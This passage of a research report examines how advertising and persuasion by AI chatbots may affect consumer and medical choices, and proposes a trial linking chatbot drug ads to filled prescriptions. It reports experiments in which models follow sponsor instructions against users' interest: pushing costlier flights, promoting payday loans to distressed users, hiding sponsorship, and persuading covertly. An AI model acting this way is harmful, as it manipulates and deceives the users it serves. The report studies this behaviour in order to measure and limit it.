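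Disclosure lowered the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 points, with an interval of about −12 to 1, so most of the effect on choices remained. Even if the reduction were about 12 points, people would still have chosen sponsored books more than twice as often as by chance. The interval includes zero, but this does not show that disclosure has no effect. The experiment also cannot separate the label's effect from the warning's.

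All five models produced similar results, including one from the Claude family, whose more advanced models showed no clear effect in the drug experiment. With about 80 people per model in each condition, Salvi and colleagues could have missed differences of 15 points between models. The Claude results from the two experiments are still compatible, because a model's answers may be unaffected by an advertisement in its input but promote a product when the company running the model instructs it to.

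### What people noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. In the chat persuasion condition, 22.3% of people reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives an average detection score of 17.9%.

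Some people report bias even when they cannot tell what the system is promoting. In the search condition, participants who reported bias correctly identified 24.4% of the books they named, which is close to guessing. Dividing the score of 2.9% by 24.4% implies that about 12% of participants in that condition reported bias. Active persuasion raised that share by only about 10 percentage points.

The score of 35.1% under disclosure is hard to interpret. These participants had read a warning and seen the labels, so many must have known that the system was promoting some books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the participants may not have thought of labelled promotion as bias, in which case the score understates what they knew.

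Telling the chatbot to conceal its intent made its persuasion harder to detect but roughly halved the effect, from 41 points above chance to 21. A company could avoid suspicion this way, but its sponsors would lose much of the benefit.

### Would people keep the book?

Participants may not have cared much which free book they chose, so Salvi and colleagues then offered each of them one dollar instead of the book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. The researchers infer that persuaded participants valued their choices as much as the others did. This is plausible, but with 400 people per condition, the study could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

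The researchers had predicted that chatbots would increase the number of people who kept a book, but the chatbots did not. Suppose that 35 of every 100 people keep their book in both the search and the chat persuasion conditions, and that they keep sponsored books as readily as others. With search placement, 8 people would keep a sponsored book and 27 would keep another. With chat persuasion, 21 would keep a sponsored book and 14 would keep another. Sponsors would gain 13 readers and other books would lose 13, which is business stealing without market expansion.

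The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points with chat placement and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points with search placement. About 35% had kept the book at first, so a 5-point fall means roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. The fall was just as large among participants who had seen labels from the start, which suggests that the labels had not made clear how the chatbot was influencing them.

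The stakes were low. When the researchers offered two dollars in a pilot, almost everyone took the money. People may be easily swayed when choosing a book worth about a dollar to them and resist more when a choice matters. On the other hand, most patients cannot compare two blood thinners the way readers can judge whether a book appeals to them.

### Following a sponsor's instructions against the user's interest

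The sponsored books were as good as the rest, so participants lost little by choosing one. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) examined what models do when the sponsored product is clearly worse value. It repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a model acts as a travel assistant for a website with airline sponsors. The model can offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar unsponsored one for $500 to $700.

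Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, recommended the expensive flight in 46.9% of trials on average. The rate ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. Two older OpenAI models averaged 53.0%. In another test, the user had already asked to book the unsponsored flight, but the open-weight models brought up the sponsored alternative in 42% of trials. They did not clearly disclose the sponsorship in 72% of the trials where they brought it up.

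Maier and colleagues also told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, and then had a user describe financial distress. The open-weight models promoted the loans in 95.8% of trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. These figures come from a keyword search, which would also count a warning against payday loans as promotion. The researchers read 30 answers and estimated this error at below 2%. That sample is too small to rule out an error several times larger, but the promotion rate would be alarming even then.

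When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, recommendations of the expensive flight fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for the OpenAI models, even though the sponsor's instructions were still in place. The table put the two prices side by side. This defence helps people who think to ask for a table, but most readers in the book experiment had no suspicion that would have prompted them to ask. It would also help less where the important differences between products are harder to tabulate than price.

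The measured rates can depend heavily on how the answers are classified. Maier and colleagues used another AI model to classify them, and at first set its output limit too low for it to finish its reasoning. That mistake alone produced a rate of 4.7% for the sponsored flight. The exact percentages from a single experiment of this kind are therefore uncertain, even when the number of trials is large.

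### Persuasion on donations and politics

Evidence from outside shopping suggests that AI persuasion can affect more costly decisions. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A donation is stronger evidence of persuasion than a stated opinion because the donor gives up money, but the ratio alone does not show how many people gave.

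Covert influence on political views was much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

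Concealment explains only part of that gap. The open conversation was about the policy throughout, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. In the book experiment, where everyone was discussing books, concealment only halved the effect. Those participants had also asked for a recommendation and had no position to defend, whereas the political chatbot was arguing against views people already held.

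Someone who asks a chatbot which treatment to consider resembles the book buyers in this respect, while a patient who distrusts a drug is more like the participants with settled political views. The small effect in the political experiment is therefore reassuring about occasional covert remarks to people who have made up their minds, but much less reassuring about a biased answer to a direct request for advice.

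### A drug maker that paid for prompts in doctors' software

Companies sold influence over medical software before chatbots arrived. Practice Fusion supplied US medical practices with electronic health records software that showed doctors alerts with clinical advice during patients' visits. In 2016, Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, agreed to pay Practice Fusion nearly $1 million for an alert about pain treatment intended to increase prescriptions of long-acting opioids.

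In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations (US Department of Justice, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations*). The company admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker. According to the department, Practice Fusion let drug companies help choose the guidelines behind its alerts, set the criteria for when an alert appeared and, in some cases, write the text. The alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards.

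This was closest to an instruction to promote a product. To the doctors, the alerts looked like neutral clinical advice, and they were not labelled as advertising. But they were fixed messages, so unlike a chatbot, they could not answer a doctor's objections or adapt their arguments.

The case proves that a drug company was willing to buy such influence and a software company to sell it. It is weaker evidence of how much the alerts changed treatment. The Justice Department stated that doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after receiving alerts that drug companies had helped design, but some of those patients would have received the same drugs anyway. Comparing visits with and without an alert would not isolate the alerts' effect, because alerts about pain appeared for patients who were already more likely to receive an opioid.

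## Estimating and testing the effect of AI advertising on treatment

No published study appears to have tracked whether people who see commercial content in an AI answer go on to fill a prescription. The television elasticities can't be applied directly, because they describe the effects of percentage changes in advertising, and drug advertising in chatbots is starting from almost nothing. It is safer to consider each step from the AI answer to the filled prescription and ask where AI advertising is likely to have a larger or smaller effect than a television commercial.

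### How AI advertising differs from television

A statin commercial reaches anyone who is watching, while a chatbot user who sees a statin advertisement may have just asked about cholesterol. According to OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads*, the company matches advertisements to the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, to the user's wider use of ChatGPT. This should make each view more effective, but more of these viewers were already about to seek treatment, and showing them an advertisement doesn't increase the number of patients.

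Search advertising is the closest older equivalent to AI advertising. In March 2009, the FDA warned 14 companies that their search advertisements for 48 drugs left out the risks. The advertisements were three lines long, too short to list side effects, so many companies withdrew them. In *How Do Restrictions on Advertising Affect Consumer Search?*, Chiou and Tucker (2020) used searches for medical devices, which the warnings did not cover, as a comparison. After the drug advertisements disappeared, people who searched for a condition seemed more likely to click on forums, herbal remedies and foreign pharmacies. There was some evidence that clicks changed less among people who searched for a drug by name. AI advertising therefore probably influences users who describe a symptom the most and those who already have a drug in mind the least.

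Relevant conversations are also rare, which limits the total effect, whereas a television commercial can reach viewers who haven't raised its subject. In the political experiment described earlier, Velez and colleagues instructed the covert chatbot to bring up universal basic income only where it fitted the conversation, and it did so in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of participants had encountered the subject, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economics news story to the chatbot's home page. By the end, 40% of participants still had not encountered it.

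A chatbot can answer objections, which should make it more persuasive than a commercial, but only if the company has it argue for the product. A labelled advertisement beside the chatbot's answer can't answer objections. The amount of argument probably matters too. In the covert conversations that Velez and colleagues studied, the sentences naming the policy totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation, which was far more persuasive. A neutral chatbot may weaken an advertisement, for example by telling a user who asks about the price that a generic would work as well.

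Viewers know that a commercial is trying to sell them something, but users may take a chatbot's suggestion as independent advice, which makes hidden promotion more effective as long as they don't notice it. Some do notice it, as participants with the covert chatbot rated it slightly more likely to be trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

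An AI company can record which user saw which advertisement, whereas television ratings only estimate how much people in a market watched. This makes a good trial much easier to run.

### Doctors, insurers and prices

We should expect a much smaller effect on prescription drug treatment than the effect on book choices that Salvi and colleagues found, because treatment also depends on the doctor, the insurer and the price. As with television advertising, some of the additional patients will probably get a generic. A chatbot could make the doctor less of a check by helping the user prepare a request for a drug, since requests strongly affect prescribing. It has less influence over what the insurer covers.

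None of this protects someone who buys a supplement or an over-the-counter medicine, a purchase that can take a few minutes. Such purchases more closely resemble the book experiment, except that buyers spend their own money. Telehealth companies that sell prescription drugs fall in between. A clinician has to approve the prescription but may work for the company that sells the drug, and the patient has already chosen the drug before the visit. These clinicians probably refuse less often than family doctors do.

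### From the answer to a filled prescription: an illustration

Suppose a million people with an untreated condition each see one commercial message about a drug in an AI system. The number of additional filled prescriptions is a million multiplied by four shares: the share who look up the drug because of the message, the share of those who then ask a doctor about it, the share of those who get a prescription because they asked, and the share of those who fill it.

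*From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) provides some evidence on the first share. It linked people's web browsing to their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the week after the AI system recommended a consumer brand to people with no recent contact with it, 7.2% searched for the brand on Google, compared with 2.9% in equivalent earlier weeks, and 5.5% visited its website, compared with 3.1%. The researchers work for a company that sells this kind of analysis. They did not randomise the recommendations, so some users may have decided during the conversation to look for the brand anyway. The 4.3-point rise in searches is therefore a reasonable high assumption for the first share.

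The low assumption comes from ordinary online advertising. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) analysed 432 experiments, in which the median campaign raised visits to the advertiser's website by 17%. A 17% increase on the 3.1% who would visit anyway is about 0.5 percentage points.

For the third share, the low figure is the 22-point rise in prescribing when actors with major depression asked for Paxil. The high figure is the 55% of actors with the milder condition who received an antidepressant after asking, which applies if the patient would not otherwise have seen a doctor. The second and fourth shares are assumptions without direct evidence.

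| Step | Low | Middle | High | Additional filled prescriptions per million if only this step varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the drug because of the message | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.3% | 59 to 508 |
| Then asks a doctor about it | 1% | 4.5% | 20% | 39 to 788 |
| Gets a prescription because of asking | 22% | 35% | 55% | 111 to 278 |
| Fills the prescription | 60% | 75% | 90% | 142 to 213 |

Using the middle value for all four assumptions, we estimate that the message leads to 177 additional filled prescriptions per million people. The estimate is 6.6 with the four low values and about 4,260, or 645 times as many, with the four high values. The largest source of uncertainty is the share of people who ask a doctor. If we knew that share, the highest estimate would be 32 times the lowest instead of 645 times.

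These figures count prescriptions for any drug for the condition, and the advertised brand might account for only a fraction of them. The figures also leave out people who already take a drug and switch brands. For a supplement, one purchase replaces the last three steps. If 5% of the people who look up the supplement buy it, the middle assumption gives 750 sales per million, about four times the figure for prescriptions.

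### Designing the trial

Existing experiments each contain part of the necessary design. Omar and colleagues tested models without patients, Salvi and colleagues tested real choices, but of books, and Velez and colleagues studied ordinary use for eight weeks but measured political opinions. According to Shryock, the team behind the drug experiment plans to go on to study how people interact with AI in real clinical cases. A trial of the effect on treatment could work as follows.

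1. Recruit users who are not taking a drug for the condition, and ask for consent to link their pharmacy records before assigning them to a group. If researchers ask afterwards, different kinds of people may agree in each group.
2. Assign each person at random to one of three arms for the whole trial. The *holdout* sees no drug promotion. The *placement* arm sees a labelled advertisement beside an unchanged answer. In the *persuasion* arm, the AI system openly argues for the sponsored drug.
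3. In every arm, record each occasion on which the person saw the promotion or would have seen it.
4. Give the assignments and exposure records to independent researchers, who link them to pharmacy records without seeing the conversations.
5. Compare the outcomes that the researchers fixed in advance.

Comparing the placement arm with the holdout gives the effect of the advertisement, and comparing the persuasion arm with the placement arm gives the additional effect of having the AI system argue for the advertised product. EconoTimes reports that ChatGPT selects advertisements separately from writing its answers, which makes the placement arm practical.

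The main outcome should be whether someone fills a prescription for any drug for the condition within six months. Researchers should also count the advertised brand and generics separately, to distinguish growth in the overall market from sales taken from competitors. For adherence, they can measure the share of everyone randomised to each arm who started the drug and had medicine for at least 80% of the six months after starting. This avoids the distortion from comparing only those who started treatment. Pharmacy records are better than insurance claims because some patients pay cash, especially at telehealth companies.

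Companies already run long holdouts. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) describes experiments in which Snap, the owner of Snapchat, withheld particular types of advertisement to see how those advertisements affected use of the app. In *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026), an app platform randomly assigned about 5 million users to see different numbers of advertisements in search results and kept each user in the same group for 66 days.

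### Recording who would have seen the advertisement

To limit dilution, the researchers need to know who in the holdout would have seen the advertisement. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) describes Google's method. Whenever the advertisement might appear to a user in either group, Google runs a simulated auction that includes it and records whether it would have won. Google then shows the advertisement only to users in the advertising group. The researchers can compare the predicted viewers in the two groups.

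The same method could work for ChatGPT. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), OpenAI sells advertising through an auction that gives weight to relevance. The simulation would also have to apply the rules that keep ads out of sensitive conversations.

In a typical ghost-ad trial, holdout users see the auction's runner-up, which may be a competitor's ad. Johnson and colleagues consider this the right comparison for an advertiser, because competitors' ads would replace its own if it stopped advertising. But researchers judging a ban on drug promotion need a holdout group that sees no drug ads. They should also track purchases of supplements and foreign medicines, since these may replace the advertised drug, as the 2009 search data suggest.

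The persuasion arm has no auction to simulate, but researchers could adapt a method from Velez and colleagues, who replayed participants' earlier conversations under the persuasive instructions to predict how often the chatbot would raise the policy. In a drug trial, a separate copy of the model with persuasive instructions could process each holdout conversation to find where it would first have promoted the drug. Predictions for later points would be less reliable because the user might have answered differently after the first promotion.

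### How many people the trial needs

If 2% of people in the holdout start treatment within six months and everyone in the advertising arm sees one message, the sample-size formula gives these numbers for 80% power.

| Assumptions in the projection | Additional starts per million | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| All low | 6.6 | 7 billion |
| All middle | 177 | 9.8 million |
| All high | 4,257 | 19,000 |

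A trial can't detect an effect as small as the lowest estimate, and detecting even the middle estimate would require far more people than are likely to consent to share their pharmacy records. A trial with 52,000 exposed people per arm could detect a rise from 2.0% to 2.25%. A null result would count against a large effect but not a small one.

That trial could still resolve the largest uncertainty in the projection. Suppose 0.1% of the holdout would ask a doctor about the drug. Under the middle assumptions, the message raises that share to 0.1675%, and a trial with about 46,000 people per arm can detect the increase. Researchers should therefore measure requests to doctors as well as prescriptions. They should preferably take the requests from doctors' notes, because participants may not accurately remember what they asked.

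Detecting an effect on adherence takes a larger sample. If half of the people who start treatment take it regularly, the rise in starts from 2.0% to 2.25% becomes a rise in adherent patients from 1.0% to 1.125%. Detecting this smaller rise takes about 106,000 people per arm, twice as many as detecting the rise in starts.

Exposure records greatly reduce the sample needed if many people never see the promotion. If half of the advertising arm sees it and the researchers can't identify the corresponding half of the holdout, they need about 203,000 people per arm to detect the effect on starts. With the records, they need 104,000 per arm, because they can restrict the analysis to the 52,000 in each arm who are predicted to see the promotion.

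Companies are also interested in randomising regions, which avoids linking individual records. OpenAI announced new measurement tools in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), and *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT as Platform Reaches 1.2 Billion Weekly Users* (2026) reports that the company is exploring regional experiments with three measurement firms. One firm has reported a statistically significant increase in purchases for the wellness brand Dose. Regional experiments would be much less sensitive for prescriptions because of dilution.

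### How the trial could go wrong

The easiest mistake is to count clicks instead of treatment. According to OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement*, the standard report for advertisers attributes a purchase or sign-up to ChatGPT if it follows a click within a set period, and may include modelled conversions. The report has no control group, so it includes people who would have bought anyway. It also misses people who saw the advertisement without clicking and later asked their doctor. WeightWatchers' reported cost per new customer was 15.3% lower from ChatGPT than from its paid search advertising, but this comparison doesn't show how many customers either channel added. Clicks don't always produce sales leads either. The marketing agency Workshop Digital paid for about 69,000 showings of its own advertisements and got about 700 clicks but no qualified lead, according to its *ChatGPT Ads*. A trial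 would reveal the mistake if the company reported many conversions but the trial's arms had similar numbers of prescriptions.

Short follow-up is another risk. Advertisers can count purchases for 7, 14 or 30 days after a click, according to Thrad's *How to Measure ChatGPT Ads*. But if someone waits two months for an appointment, researchers need at least eight months of follow-up to measure six months of adherence. If a gap between the arms appears early and then closes, that would suggest the advertising led people to start treatment sooner but didn't increase the number who started.

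An advertisement can increase treatment without increasing the brand's sales if its effect spills over to generics or competing drugs. A study that measures only the brand's sales could then wrongly conclude that the advertisement failed.

The AI system may also change during the trial. Velez and colleagues changed their platform after five weeks, but kept the comparison fair by making the same changes in every arm. An update that reached only one arm would make the comparison unfair. Even an update in every arm changes what the trial measures, since the new model may be more or less persuasive. The researchers should keep the same model if possible, or otherwise record its version and check whether the effect changed on the date of the update. Advertising policies may change during the trial too. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI changed its rules on health and finance advertisements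 four times between March and August 2026.

Delivery software can also undo the randomisation by showing each advertisement to the people most likely to respond to it, so that the placement and persuasion arms reach different kinds of people. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) describes precautions from a social media experiment, including launching all the advertisements at once with equal budgets and telling the platform to maximise reach instead of engagement. Researchers can also check for this problem by using exposure records to compare the prescriptions that predicted viewers in each arm had before the trial.

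The AI company controls most of the data needed for these checks. OpenAI promises in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) not to share conversations or personal details with advertisers. This protects users but prevents advertisers from verifying the results, and an analyst quoted by Digiday argued that outside verification is therefore required. For a drug trial, an independent group should hold the assignment list and have a contractual right to publish whatever it finds. Researchers can also gain full control by building their own chatbot, as Velez and colleagues did. However, participants in that study were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week and knew they were being studied, so they may not have behaved like ordinary users.

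### Consent and the limits of persuasion

People may be reluctant to share health conversations with a company that sells advertising. Participants in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) worried that AI companies would use what they disclosed to target advertisements for sexual and reproductive health products. Researchers running a trial should therefore ask separately for permission to use conversations and pharmacy records, and guarantee that neither will be used to target advertising. People who agree may trust the AI system more than those who decline. In the political experiment, the effect was larger among participants who trusted the chatbot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

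Participants also learn during consent that they may see promotion, which could reduce its effect. The reduction may be modest, since most of the effect in the book experiment remained despite a warning and labels.

An ethics board could probably accept a placement arm for an approved drug, because advertising these drugs is legal in the United States and a doctor still decides whether to prescribe them. The holdout is easier to justify because its members simply don't see the advertisements. But under OpenAI's current rules, the trial would have to use a disease awareness campaign or another chatbot.

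Open persuasion is harder to justify because it might lead someone to start an unsuitable drug. A board might allow it for a treatment that guidelines recommend but many people don't receive, such as statins for people at high risk of heart disease. The researchers would need to exclude people for whom the drug is unsafe, require the AI system to state the main risks, and stop that arm of the trial if there were signs of harm.

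Ethics boards should not approve experiments that covertly persuade people about a real medicine. Two university boards exempted the political experiment from full review, but its participants risked changing their opinion on a policy, whereas a medicine can cause side effects. Salvi and colleagues could tell people afterwards which books the chatbot had promoted and let them choose again, but a patient can't undo a reaction to a drug. Researchers could instead ask participants to choose treatments for fictional patients, then reveal the promotion before the participants leave. This would show whether hidden promotion changes medical choices, but not how many people would fill a prescription.
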